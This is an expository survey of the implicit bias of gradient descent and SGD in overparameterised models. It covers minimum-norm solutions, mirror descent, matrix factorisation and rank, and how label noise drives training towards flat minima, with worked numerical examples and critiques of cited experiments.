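Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derive this formula for gradient flow in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*. They also prove that full-batch gradient descent with a small enough step size stays close to the linear model, within a distance that shrinks as one over the square root of the width. When they trained three-layer ReLU networks on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, the kernel's relative change was roughly proportional to one over the width.

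By the row-space argument, the formula also holds for SGD on the linear model, whatever the data order. For it to hold for the network itself, the weights must also stay close to their starting values under SGD. Lee and colleagues cite proofs that they do if the network is wide enough. Data order therefore has no effect on the final predictions in the infinite-width limit.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, prove that gradient flow reaches the solution with the minimum-norm change from initialisation, in two equivalent senses. Its weights are the closest to $w_0$ among all weights that fit the data in the linear model. Its difference from $f_0$ has the smallest kernel norm among all functions that fit. The kernel norm of a function $g$ is the length of the shortest vector $u$ with $\phi(x)^{\top}u=g(x)$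 for every $x$. The final weights themselves are not small, because they have barely moved from their random initial values.

Neither description involves the loss, so training on the squared error and training on the fourth power of the error lead to the same function. The result does not cover cross-entropy, because the weights then keep growing and eventually take the network out of the lazy regime.

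### Why the starting function makes runs differ

Rearranging the formula separates the effect of the labels from the effect of the start:

$$f(x)=K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}y+\Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The first term is the function the network would learn if its initial function were zero. The bracket is the error the same network would make in reconstructing $f_0$ from its values at the training inputs. This error is zero at those inputs but usually not elsewhere. In linear regression, $f_0(x)=x^{\top}w_0$ and the bracket becomes $x^{\top}Pw_0$, the null-space term.

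In an infinitely wide network the kernel is the same in every run, so all disagreement between runs comes from differences in $f_0$. Lee and colleagues show that the predictions at a given input then follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the first term. Averaging predictions over many random starts therefore approaches the function of smallest kernel norm, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also notes. Zhang and colleagues prove that if $f_0$ averages to zero over random starts, the bracketed term adds its mean square to the expected squared test error.

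A zero starting function removes the bracket, but tiny starting weights are a poor way to get one, because they take the network out of the lazy regime. Zhang and colleagues instead train two copies of the network with identical starting weights and use

$$\frac{f(x,w)-f(x,w')}{\sqrt2}$$

as the output. The copies cancel at the start. Each contributes half of the original kernel, so the combined kernel is unchanged. All infinitely wide networks that start this way end at the same function. At finite width the kernel still depends on the random weights, so some disagreement remains. The method is now common in proofs, including those in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024).

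Zhang and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on 400 examples of Boston house prices, using full-batch gradient descent. The rearranged formula predicted the network's test outputs well, and the antisymmetric start gave a much lower test error. However, their starting weights were five times the size that a common scheme prescribes, which makes $f_0$ unusually large. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that subtracting $f_0$ from the output greatly improved lazily trained networks. It made no difference to networks whose features changed during training, because their final outputs were much larger than $f_0$.

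### The nearest solution outside the lazy regime

A 2021 theorem covers SGD directly and does not require a linear model. Azizan, Lale and Hassibi, in *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models*, study a family of algorithms that includes SGD. Stochastic mirror descent uses a strictly convex function $\psi$ of the weights, called the potential, and takes its steps in $\nabla\psi(w)$ instead of $w$:

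$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1})=\nabla\psi(w_t)-\eta\nabla\ell_i(w_t).$$

The potential $\frac12\|w\|^2$ gives SGD. Each potential has its own measure of distance, the Bregman divergence

$$D_\psi(w,w')=\psi(w)-\psi(w')-\nabla\psi(w')^{\top}(w-w'),$$

which for SGD is half the squared Euclidean distance.

The theorem requires the start to lie within a small divergence $\varepsilon$ of some interpolating solution $w$. At every point $w'$ that close to $w$, and for every example, the loss must satisfy

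$$\nabla\ell_i(w')^{\top}(w'-w)\ge\ell_i(w').$$

This means that a small enough SGD step on any example moves the weights towards $w$, as in linear regression. The model's first and second derivatives must also be bounded in this region.

Under these conditions, SGD with a small fixed step size converges to an interpolating solution. The divergence between this solution and the interpolating solution nearest to the start is $o(\varepsilon)$, so it shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$ as the start moves closer to a solution. The two-weight network behaves this way under gradient flow. Training from $(2,0)$ ends 0.6% further from the start than the nearest solution is, while training from $(4,0)$, which is closer to a solution, ends only 0.05% further.

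The theorem holds for any data order that keeps returning to every example. Two runs from the same weights may still reach different solutions, but the theorem limits how much they can differ, because each must end near the solution closest to those weights.

Azizan and colleagues also conclude that SGD started around zero approximately minimises the Euclidean norm of the weights. That does not follow for a multi-layer network without bias terms. When all the weights are zero, the gradients vanish but the loss is positive, so the inequality the theorem requires fails. The theorem still supports their claim about the nearest solution.

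The experiments used a four-layer network on MNIST, with six random starts, and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with eight. They compared SGD with mirror descent using potentials based on the 1-norm (approximately), the 3-norm and the 10-norm. Of the solutions reached from each start, SGD's was always the closest to that start in Euclidean distance. From one start, the reported distances were 562 for SGD, 1,240 for the 3-norm, 3,150 for the 1-norm and 6,890 for the 10-norm.

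The comparison between different starts is much weaker evidence. On CIFAR-10, SGD's solutions lay 560 to 610 from their own starts and 2,800 to 2,900 from the others, figures that match squared Euclidean distances. The network has 11 million weights, most of which start with variance 0.0001, so the squared distance between two independent starts is about 2,200. Adding the roughly 580 that a run travels gives 2,780, close to the observed range. Almost any algorithm that moved the weights this far would have produced the same pattern.

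The comparison between algorithms avoids this problem, but it covers only four algorithms, and there may be a nearer solution that none of them found. All the runs also used cross-entropy and stopped at zero classification error, so they did not fit the labels exactly, which the theorem assumes. The solution nearest in Euclidean distance was also not always the best predictor, since potentials based on high norms gave a lower test error than SGD on CIFAR-10.

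### ReLU regression and the examples that stay active

The simplest ReLU network is a single neuron that predicts $\max(w^{\top}x,0)$. An example is active when $w^{\top}x>0$. An inactive example has zero gradient, so it does not affect training until it becomes active. The neuron cannot output a negative number, so its best prediction for a negative label is zero. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the shortest $w$ that fits every positive label exactly and has $w^{\top}x\le0$ for every example with a negative label.

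*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses when full-batch gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution. Once the set of active examples stops changing, training is ordinary linear regression on that set. It ends at the weights that fit those examples and are closest to the weights when the set stopped changing.

The main theorem assumes random inputs of such high dimension that they are nearly orthogonal. The starting weights are small, lie in the row space and make every example active. If all labels are positive, every example stays active and gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution exactly.

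Negative labels create a gap between the trained weights and the minimum-norm solution. The first step pushes the weights away from each input $x_j$ with a negative label by about $\eta|y_j|\|x_j\|$. The example then becomes inactive, so no later step corrects the overshoot. The theorem uses a step size of order $1/\|x\|^2$, which makes each overshoot of order $|y_j|/\|x\|$. The overshoots are nearly orthogonal, so $n_-$ negative labels of similar size produce a total gap of order $\sqrt{n_-}\,|y|/\|x\|$. The paper proves upper and lower bounds of this order.

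Long inputs make the absolute distance between the two solutions small, which fits the paper's description of them as very close, but they also make the minimum-norm solution short. With $n_+$ positive labels, its length is of order $\sqrt{n_+}\,|y|/\|x\|$. If positive and negative labels are equally common, the distance therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of that length, however high the dimension.

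Mini-batches can have a much larger effect here than in linear regression. Suppose that $x_1=(1,0)$ has label 1 and $x_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ has label −1, and start both weights at a tiny positive number. The full-batch rows below use the sum of the two gradients:

| Training | Final weights | Prediction for $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, very small steps | (1, −0.75) | 1 |
| Full batch, step size ½ | (1, −0.82) | 1 |
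| One example at a time, step size ½, $x_1$ first | (1, −0.94) | 1 |
| One example at a time, step size ½, $x_2$ first | (−0.30, −0.40) | 0 |

The first row is the minimum-norm solution. In the last row, the step on $x_2$ makes both examples inactive, so training stops without fitting $x_1$. Full-batch training can fail in the same way from a random start. In the paper's simulations, examples with positive labels that started inactive stayed inactive.

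Outside high dimensions, there may be no general rule for which solution training reaches, even with full-batch training. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes a result that Vardi and Shamir proved in 2021 for gradient flow on a single ReLU neuron. Any function of the weights that is always minimised by the zero-loss solution training reaches from zero must have the same value at all nonzero weights, so it cannot be used to tell one solution from another. With a strictly increasing activation, such as leaky ReLU, gradient flow on a single neuron reaches the solution nearest its starting point.

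The norm still gives a rough guide, because the solution is at most twice as long as the minimum-norm solution $w_*$. To see why, suppose that all labels are non-negative and $w_*$ gives zero loss. For an active example with error $r=w^{\top}x_i-y_i$,

$$r\,x_i^{\top}(w-w_*)\ge r^2.$$

The two sides are equal if $y_i>0$. If $y_i=0$, then $x_i^{\top}w_*\le0$, which can only increase the left side. A small enough step therefore never moves the weights farther from $w_*$. If the weights start near zero, they stay within about $\|w_*\|$ of $w_*$, so their final norm is at most about $2\|w_*\|$. Vardi and Shamir's result is for gradient flow, but this calculation also covers single-example SGD with step size below $2/\|x_i\|^2$.

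Results for larger ReLU networks hold only under special conditions. The 2026 paper finds the same kind of gap for two neurons with outputs of opposite sign, and its extension to more neurons requires starting weights that make different neurons active on different examples. Vardi cites a 2022 proof that, for exactly orthogonal inputs, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks can reach the smallest weights that fit the data, but neither this proof nor the 2026 theorems cover SGD.

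### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a partly observed matrix. One method writes the matrix as a product $W=W_2W_1$ and trains both factors to fit the observed entries. The factors are large enough to produce any matrix, so many products fit the observed entries. A bias towards low rank, meaning few nonzero singular values, would be useful. A 20-by-20 matrix of rank 2 has 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom (*Compressive Sensing*, 2026).

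In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that full-batch gradient descent with small enough steps and starting weights close enough to zero finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). They proved it for gradient flow in a special case where the measurement matrices commute. The conjecture extends the $\ell_1$ result for diagonal linear networks, since the nuclear norm of a diagonal matrix is the $\ell_1$ norm of its diagonal. It is also a claim about the smallest weights, because the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce $W$ is twice its nuclear norm.

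Experiments in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) cast doubt on the conjecture that gradient descent on matrix factorisations finds the solution with minimum nuclear norm. Gradient descent and nuclear-norm minimisation both recovered the true matrix when many entries were observed. When few were observed, gradient descent found matrices with lower effective rank but higher nuclear norm than those found by nuclear-norm minimisation.

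Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then constructed a problem in which low norm and low rank conflict:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}z&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where $z$ is the only missing entry. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, is 2 when the singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates:

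| $z$ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm gives $z=0$, and minimising any other norm also keeps $z$ within a bounded range. Gradient flow can instead send $z$ to infinity. If the factors start balanced, meaning that $W_2^{\top}W_2=W_1W_1^{\top}$, the determinant of their product never changes sign. Suppose it starts positive. Then

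$$W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}$$

throughout training. As the loss goes to zero, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, so $W_{11}$ must grow without limit. When half the sum of squared errors has fallen to 0.0001, $W_{22}$ is at most 0.014 and $W_{11}$ is already at least about 70.

For common random initialisations, the determinant is positive with probability one half, and shrinking the initial weights does not change its sign. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss converges to zero when the factors are balanced and their product starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments, the missing entry also grew as gradient descent with small steps reduced the loss.

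No norm can describe the implicit bias of matrix factorisation in general, because in this counterexample every norm of the learned matrix goes to infinity, as do the weights and their distance from the start. This divergence depends on an observed entry of exactly zero, but training can still conflict with minimising the nuclear norm when that entry is not zero. If it is 0.1 and the determinant starts positive, any exact fit that training reaches must have $z\ge10$ and a nuclear norm of at least 10.1, whereas the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2.

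The original conjecture assumed that the trained matrix has a finite limit, so an example with a diverging entry does not strictly refute it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a formal counterexample and proposes an explanation based on rank instead of norm. Under certain assumptions, gradient flow from a vanishingly small start first fits the data as well as a rank-1 matrix can, then moves to rank 2, and so on until the fit is exact.

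The mechanism is easiest to see when every entry is observed and the target is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. If training starts from $\alpha I$, an eigenvalue $\mu$ of the target appears in the product at about time $\ln(1/\alpha)/(2\mu)$. With $\alpha=10^{-6}$ and eigenvalues 4 and 1, these times are about 1.7 and 6.9, so the product has approximately rank 1 between them. Wang and Chou (2026) prove in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* that such a low-rank phase survives small errors in the target, again for full-batch gradient descent. The phase is temporary if the target has full rank.

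Gradient noise may strengthen the preference for low rank. *SGD vs GD* (Xu, Galanti and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that SGD with weight decay can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one in multi-layer linear networks, while gradient descent cannot. But low rank is not a general replacement for the norm. Vardi cites a proof that gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks with small datasets has no bias towards low-rank weight matrices.

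## Does gradient noise lead SGD to flat solutions?

Gradient noise can lead SGD to flat solutions, but only if it persists after the model fits the data. Ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes at an exact fit, whereas label noise redrawn at every step does not. Even persistent noise can move SGD towards sharper solutions if the model has several outputs and some have much noisier labels than others.

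### A model with two weights

Take again the network that predicts $uvx$, with a single training input of 1, label $y$ and loss $\frac12(uv-y)^2$. On the curve of zero-loss solutions, $uv=y$, the Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, $u^2+v^2$, which is also the squared length of the weight vector. The flattest solutions are therefore those with the shortest weight vectors, where $u^2=v^2$.

If $r$ is the prediction minus the label, an SGD step changes $u$ to $u-\eta rv$ and $v$ to $v-\eta ru$. Squaring both and subtracting gives

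$$u_{t+1}^2-v_{t+1}^2=(1-\eta^2r_t^2)\,(u_t^2-v_t^2).$$

The same shrinkage occurs in diagonal linear networks, where gradient flow keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant but finite steps of moderate size reduce it. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* to show that repeated noisy steps lead to balanced weights.

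Without label noise, the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ stops shrinking when the model fits the label. Starting from $(2,0)$ with $y=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, training reduces it only from 4 to 3.94. Mini-batch noise from additional examples would also stop at an exact fit.

Now redraw the label at every step, with a random error of standard deviation 0.5. The squared residual then averages about 0.25, so each step multiplies the imbalance by about 0.9975 and halves it in about 277 steps:

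| Steps after the first fit | $u^2-v^2$ | Weights | Hessian trace | $uv$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.94 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 | 1 |
| 277 | 1.97 | (1.55, 0.65) | 2.81 | 1 |
| 554 | 0.98 | (1.27, 0.79) | 2.23 | 1 |
| 831 | 0.49 | (1.13, 0.89) | 2.06 | 1 |
| Limit | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

In the table, the residual is just the label error. In an actual run, $uv$ also jitters around 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 at first and 0.17 near the end, so the residuals are larger and the weights balance somewhat sooner. Apart from this jitter, the predictions stay the same while the weights change a great deal, so two runs with different weights can make the same predictions.

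### The drift along zero-loss solutions

In a larger overparameterised network, the zero-loss solutions usually form a curved surface. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues found in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) that redrawn labels make SGD drift along this surface towards solutions with a smaller Hessian trace. The drift is surprising at first because the full gradient is zero everywhere on this surface and the noise averages to zero.

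The drift comes from the jitter around the surface. Let $f_i(w)$ be the output on example $i$. At a zero-loss solution, label errors $\varepsilon_i$ of variance $\sigma^2$ move the weights by $\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i\in B}\varepsilon_i\nabla f_i$. These updates are perpendicular to the surface, because moving along it leaves every $f_i$ unchanged. They push the weights off the surface, and the gradient pulls them back.

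The Hessian on the surface is $H=\frac1n\sum_i\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$ for the squared-error loss, and the covariance of each kick is $\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{b}H$. By the same calculation as for redrawn labels in linear regression, the variance of the jitter along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $s$ settles at

$$V=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{b\,(2-\eta s)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2b}.$$

Gradient noise is larger in steeper directions, but the pull back towards the minimum is also stronger. When steps are small, the two effects cancel, and the parameters fluctuate equally in every direction in which the loss curves.

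A displacement $\xi$ from the surface raises the loss by about $\frac12\xi^{\top}H\xi$, which averages to

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4b}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The jittering weights therefore have a higher average loss where the surface is sharper, and the gradient of this average pushes them along the surface towards flatter places by an amount proportional to $\eta^2$ per step. For the two-weight network, this calculation gives the same rate as the exact identity.

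*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) extended the result to larger step sizes. SGD then approaches a stationary point of the sum of the training loss and a penalty on the Hessian's eigenvalues. The penalty's strength is proportional to $\eta\sigma^2/b$, and momentum of 0.9 multiplies it by 10. For small steps the penalty is a quarter of the Hessian's trace, but larger steps penalise large eigenvalues disproportionately.

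The drift takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps to change the weights noticeably, but Blanc and colleagues' analysis was valid for only about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps. At $\eta=0.001$ that is roughly 63,000 steps, compared with the million needed. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) covered the longer period in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. They proved that as the step size goes to zero, the path of SGD with redrawn labels approaches a deterministic flow that stays on the surface and decreases the Hessian trace.

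Damian and colleagues tested the drift by starting ResNet-18 from two solutions that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set but generalised poorly. One came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from fitting random labels and then the true ones, and had a test accuracy of 48%. When they trained further with labels flipped at random with probability 0.2, the Hessian trace fell and test accuracy rose. Accuracy reached the level of ordinary SGD from random weights in the first case and came within one percentage point of it in the second. The trace and the accuracy were strongly correlated, but this does not show that flatness caused the improvement, since the label noise could have affected both.

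### Why the shape of the noise matters

The drift towards a smaller trace depends on the label-noise covariance being proportional to the Hessian. Other noise of the same overall size can have a quite different effect. *Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compares label noise with Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction, using a linear predictor whose coefficients are squares, $v_j^2$.

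Once this model fits the data, a label error $\varepsilon$ on an example with input $x$ multiplies $v_j$ by $1+\eta\varepsilon x_j$. A factor of 1.1 followed by one of 0.9 leaves 0.99 of the original weight, so label noise gradually shrinks the weights. The gradient restores those needed to fit the data, while the rest keep shrinking. Gaussian noise adds perturbations of the same size to large and small weights, so it has no such effect.

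HaoChen and colleagues prove that training with label noise recovers sparse true coefficients however large the initial weights are, given a suitable step-size schedule and enough examples (roughly the square of the number of nonzero coefficients). With Gaussian noise, the weights have no stable long-run distribution if there are at most a third as many examples as weights, even when all the true coefficients are zero. In large-batch training of VGG19, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, adding label noise improved validation performance by about 15 percentage points and matched small-batch training, while Gaussian noise improved it by only about 2.

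Li and colleagues' framework explains part of the difference. Noise that is equal in all directions has a component along the zero-loss surface, so the weights wander randomly along it. They also drift towards a smaller sum of the logarithms of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, rather than a smaller trace.

Mini-batch noise resembles label noise in that each example's gradient is a multiple of $\nabla f_i$. With mini-batch noise, the multiple is the example's current residual, whose size can vary between examples and change during training. Damian and colleagues construct a case in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever. No fixed measure of sharpness can keep decreasing around a cycle, so the result for redrawn labels does not carry over to mini-batch noise in general.

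### When flat solutions have small norms

In a two-layer diagonal linear network, the flattest zero-loss solution, as measured by the Hessian trace, minimises a weighted $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients rather than their Euclidean norm. Each coefficient is $\theta_j=p_j^2-q_j^2$, and the trace at a zero-loss solution is a weighted sum of the terms $p_j^2+q_j^2$, with weights proportional to the mean square of each feature. The smallest possible value of $p_j^2+q_j^2$ for a given $\theta_j$ is $|\theta_j|$, so minimising the trace minimises the weighted sum of the $|\theta_j|$.

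Li and colleagues prove that the drift reaches this solution from almost any starting point. If $\kappa$ of the $d$ true coefficients are nonzero, SGD with redrawn labels leaves the lazy regime and can recover them from about $\kappa\ln d$ Gaussian examples, whereas full-batch gradient descent from very large weights needs a number proportional to $d$.

The relevant norm changes with depth. Suppose that $\theta_j$ is a product of $D$ weights. The Hessian trace is smallest when they all have absolute value $|\theta_j|^{1/D}$. The derivative of $\theta_j$ with respect to each weight then has absolute value $|\theta_j|^{1-1/D}$, so with equally scaled features the flattest solution minimises

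$$\sum_j|\theta_j|^{2-2/D}.$$

This is the $\ell_1$ norm for two layers, but it approaches the squared Euclidean norm as the depth grows, so in very deep diagonal networks the flattest solution is close to the minimum-norm solution of linear regression.

Full weight matrices behave differently. Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, study products of two or more matrices fitted to linear measurements of an unknown matrix. They assume that the measurements preserve the size of every rank-1 matrix up to a relative error $\delta$. The smallest Hessian trace that can produce a $d_0\times d_D$ matrix $M$ is then

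$$(1\pm\delta)\,D\,(d_0d_D)^{1/D}\,\|M\|_*^{2-2/D},$$

where $\|M\|_*$ is the nuclear norm. This always increases with the nuclear norm, so the flattest solution has nearly the smallest nuclear norm at any depth. If $\delta=0.1$, its nuclear norm is at most 22% above the minimum.

Minimising the nuclear norm is a much better way to recover a low-rank matrix than minimising the Euclidean norm. For a 100-by-100 matrix and 2,000 Gaussian measurements, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm has an expected squared error of 80% of the matrix's squared norm. The number of measurements required for the flattest solution to recover the matrix grows with the rank times the sum of the dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, rather than with the product of the dimensions. Gatmiry and colleagues analyse the flattest solution but do not prove that SGD reaches it. Their assumption also excludes matrix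 completion, in which each measurement reveals a single entry.

A flat solution need not have a small norm. Aladrah and colleagues replace each coefficient with $\frac12v(3u^2-v^2+3)$, whose first derivatives are zero at $(u,v)=(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, where the coefficient is $+1$ and $-1$ respectively. Solutions made up of these coefficients are perfectly flat if they fit the data exactly. In simulations, stochastic training favoured binary coefficients and performed about as well as a model with an explicit, tuned penalty.

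### Solutions too sharp for the step size

Step size and batch size also limit sharpness through a mechanism that does not require noise at the solution. As in linear regression, full-batch gradient descent moves away from a solution if the Hessian there has an eigenvalue above $2/\eta$. In the two-weight network with $\eta=0.1$, this happens when $u^2+v^2>20$.

Mini-batches can lower the limit. Consider one weight $w$ and examples with losses $\frac12a_iw^2$, all of which are zero at $w=0$. An SGD step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a_B$, where $a_B$ is the average curvature in the batch. For batches drawn with replacement, the expected squared distance from the solution is multiplied by

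$$(1-\eta\bar a)^2+\frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)}{b},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average curvature over the dataset. Suppose that half the examples have curvature 20 and half have curvature 0. Full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes below 0.2. For SGD, the expected squared distance shrinks only below 0.16 with batches of four and below 0.1 with single examples. The noise vanishes at the solution but grows with the distance from it, so SGD can move away from a solution where gradient descent would stay.

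The bound of about $1/\eta$ on the $\ell_1$ norm in diagonal linear networks comes from this kind of argument. Stability rules out solutions that are too sharp, but it does not favour the flattest of those that remain. Full-batch training often increases a network's sharpness until the largest eigenvalue stays around $2/\eta$, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, use this pattern to motivate their study of flat solutions.

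### When noise leads to sharper solutions

The results on redrawn labels by Blanc, Damian, Li and their colleagues concern models with one output. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that the conclusion can reverse for models with several outputs. Following earlier work, they assume that SGD with small steps minimises the training loss plus $\eta/4$ times the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient. Among solutions with equal loss, SGD would then select the one whose mini-batch gradients fluctuate least.

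Small fluctuations do not always mean a small Hessian trace. Suppose that the errors on different outputs are independent of the inputs and of one another, and that output $k$ has error variance $\sigma_k^2$. If $f_k$ is that output, then for single examples

$$\text{Hessian trace}=\sum_k\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_k\|^2,\qquad \text{fluctuation}=\sum_k\sigma_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_k\|^2 .$$

When the variances are equal, the two quantities are proportional and SGD selects the flattest solution. But an output with clean labels can have a very large gradient and add little to the fluctuation if the variances differ.

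Xu and colleagues solve the minimisation exactly for linear networks of any depth. For a two-layer network that learns to copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs, the flattest solution has a Hessian trace of 8. SGD selects this solution when both outputs have equally noisy labels. If the standard deviation of the label error is one tenth as large on the second output as on the first, SGD selects a solution with a trace of 18.7. If it is one hundredth as large, the trace is about 146.

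These sharper solutions have a large weight from the second hidden unit to the clean output and a small weight into that unit. The large weight amplifies only the clean output's errors, which are small. The small weight keeps the hidden unit's activity low, so both outputs' errors have less effect on the second layer's gradients.

The trace of the selected solution does not depend on the starting weights, so a run gets flatter if it starts from a sharper point than that solution and sharper if it starts from a flatter one. A fall in sharpness during one run is therefore weak evidence that SGD favours flatness in general.

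Xu and colleagues also trained small networks with equal and unequal label noise. In a three-layer linear network, unequal noise made the solution sharper, and sharpness stopped increasing when they switched to full-batch gradient descent. Unequal noise was also associated with sharper solutions in two-layer ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a small transformer, with both squared error and cross-entropy. For MNIST, they compared noise with a standard deviation of 10 on all ten label components with noise that had a standard deviation of 10 on five components and 1 on the other five.

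The experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the noise was artificial and very large. The unequal condition also had less total noise, which could have slowed any drift towards flatness. Xu and colleagues suggest that an imbalance arises naturally in language models, because common function words are easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but their experiments do not test this.

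The theory also requires some training error to remain at the end of training, because gradient noise is zero at every exact fit and so cannot favour one exact fit over another.

### Mini-batch noise under Adam

Adam's running averages complicate the relation between batch size and flatness. The parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how long the averages of the gradients and squared gradients last, respectively. Their common values of 0.9 and 0.999 correspond to roughly 10 and 1,000 steps.

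In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) approximate Adam by an algorithm without memory plus a correction. In full-batch training with $\beta_1<\beta_2$, the correction pushes the weights towards sharper regions. Sharpness here is how much the loss can rise when every weight moves by a small fixed amount, and it is approximately proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Mini-batch noise adds terms that can counteract this push.

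The balance depends on how the batch size compares with the noise scale

$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\|\nabla L\|^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients. If $\beta_1=0.9$ and the batch is much smaller than $2\mathcal{B}$, raising $\beta_2$ strengthens the bias towards flatness. If the batch is much larger, raising $\beta_2$ weakens it. The derivation replaces each weight's noise-to-signal ratio with a single average, so it predicts the direction of the effect and not its size.

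Cattaneo and Shigida found this reversal in a small transformer trained on the WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted. A larger $\beta_2$ mostly improved the best validation result with small batches and worsened it with large ones. The reversal also appeared in the sharpness of a 280-million-parameter Llama-3 model trained with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens without repeating data. We therefore cannot infer the effect of mini-batch noise on flatness under Adam from batch size alone.

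### When flatness implies good predictions

Flat solutions provably predict well in some models, including the diagonal networks above when the true coefficients are sparse, and matrix factorisation when the true matrix has low rank. Qiao and Wang also describe a 2024 result for two-layer ReLU networks with one input and squared error. In these networks, flat solutions cannot overfit noisy labels because every solution that interpolates those labels is sharp.

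The same networks can overfit at flat solutions if they use the logistic loss. Qiao and Wang prove that for any labels on $n$ evenly spaced inputs, some weights classify every example correctly with margin $\gamma$ and have a largest Hessian eigenvalue of at most order

$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

This goes to zero as $\gamma$ grows, even if the labels are random. The logistic loss becomes flat when the model is very confident, whether or not its confidence is justified. For classification networks, a small Hessian trace may therefore partly reflect confidence. Qiao and Wang recover generalisation guarantees by adding conditions, such as a bound on the size of the weights.

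A sharp solution can predict as well as a flat one. In the two-weight network, the weights $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(1,1)$ give the same function, but their Hessian traces are 100.01 and 2. Dinh and colleagues made the same point about ReLU networks in 2017. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it can change the sharpness without changing the outputs. Researchers have since proposed sharpness measures that are unaffected by such rescaling, but Cattaneo and Shigida describe the evidence linking them to generalisation as mixed.

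### How a drift can reduce prediction variance

If every run drifts to the same solution, differences due to initialisation and earlier data order disappear. In the two-weight network, redrawing the labels halves any difference in $u^2-v^2$ between runs about every 277 steps, so the variance of $u^2-v^2$ across runs falls by a factor of four over the same period. This has no direct effect on predictions, because all zero-loss weights give the same function. But predictions also fluctuate less around flatter solutions. As the weights in the table become balanced, the prediction variance at the training input falls from about 0.07 to 0.03.

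In diagonal linear networks, different zero-loss solutions can give different predictions, so the drift matters more. Under the conditions of Li and colleagues' theorem, runs from almost any initialisation approach the same coefficients, so the contributions of initialisation, earlier data order and their interaction to prediction variance go to zero. Only the variation from recent label errors remains, and it shrinks as the step size does.

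Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, prove a similar result for a class of nonlinear networks,

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(w_j^{\top}x),$$

with activations such as $\phi(z)=z^3+z$ and linearly independent training inputs. From any start, training with redrawn labels and small enough steps approaches the smallest Hessian trace possible at zero loss. Every hidden unit then has the same value on a given training input, $w_j^{\top}x_i=\phi^{-1}(y_i/m)$.

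This removes only part of the prediction variance. The gradient for each $w_j$ is a combination of training inputs, so the null-space part of $w_j$ never changes, just as in linear regression. Runs agree on new inputs in the row space but can disagree elsewhere if they start from different weights. The Hessian trace does not depend on the null-space parts, so minimising it cannot remove this disagreement.

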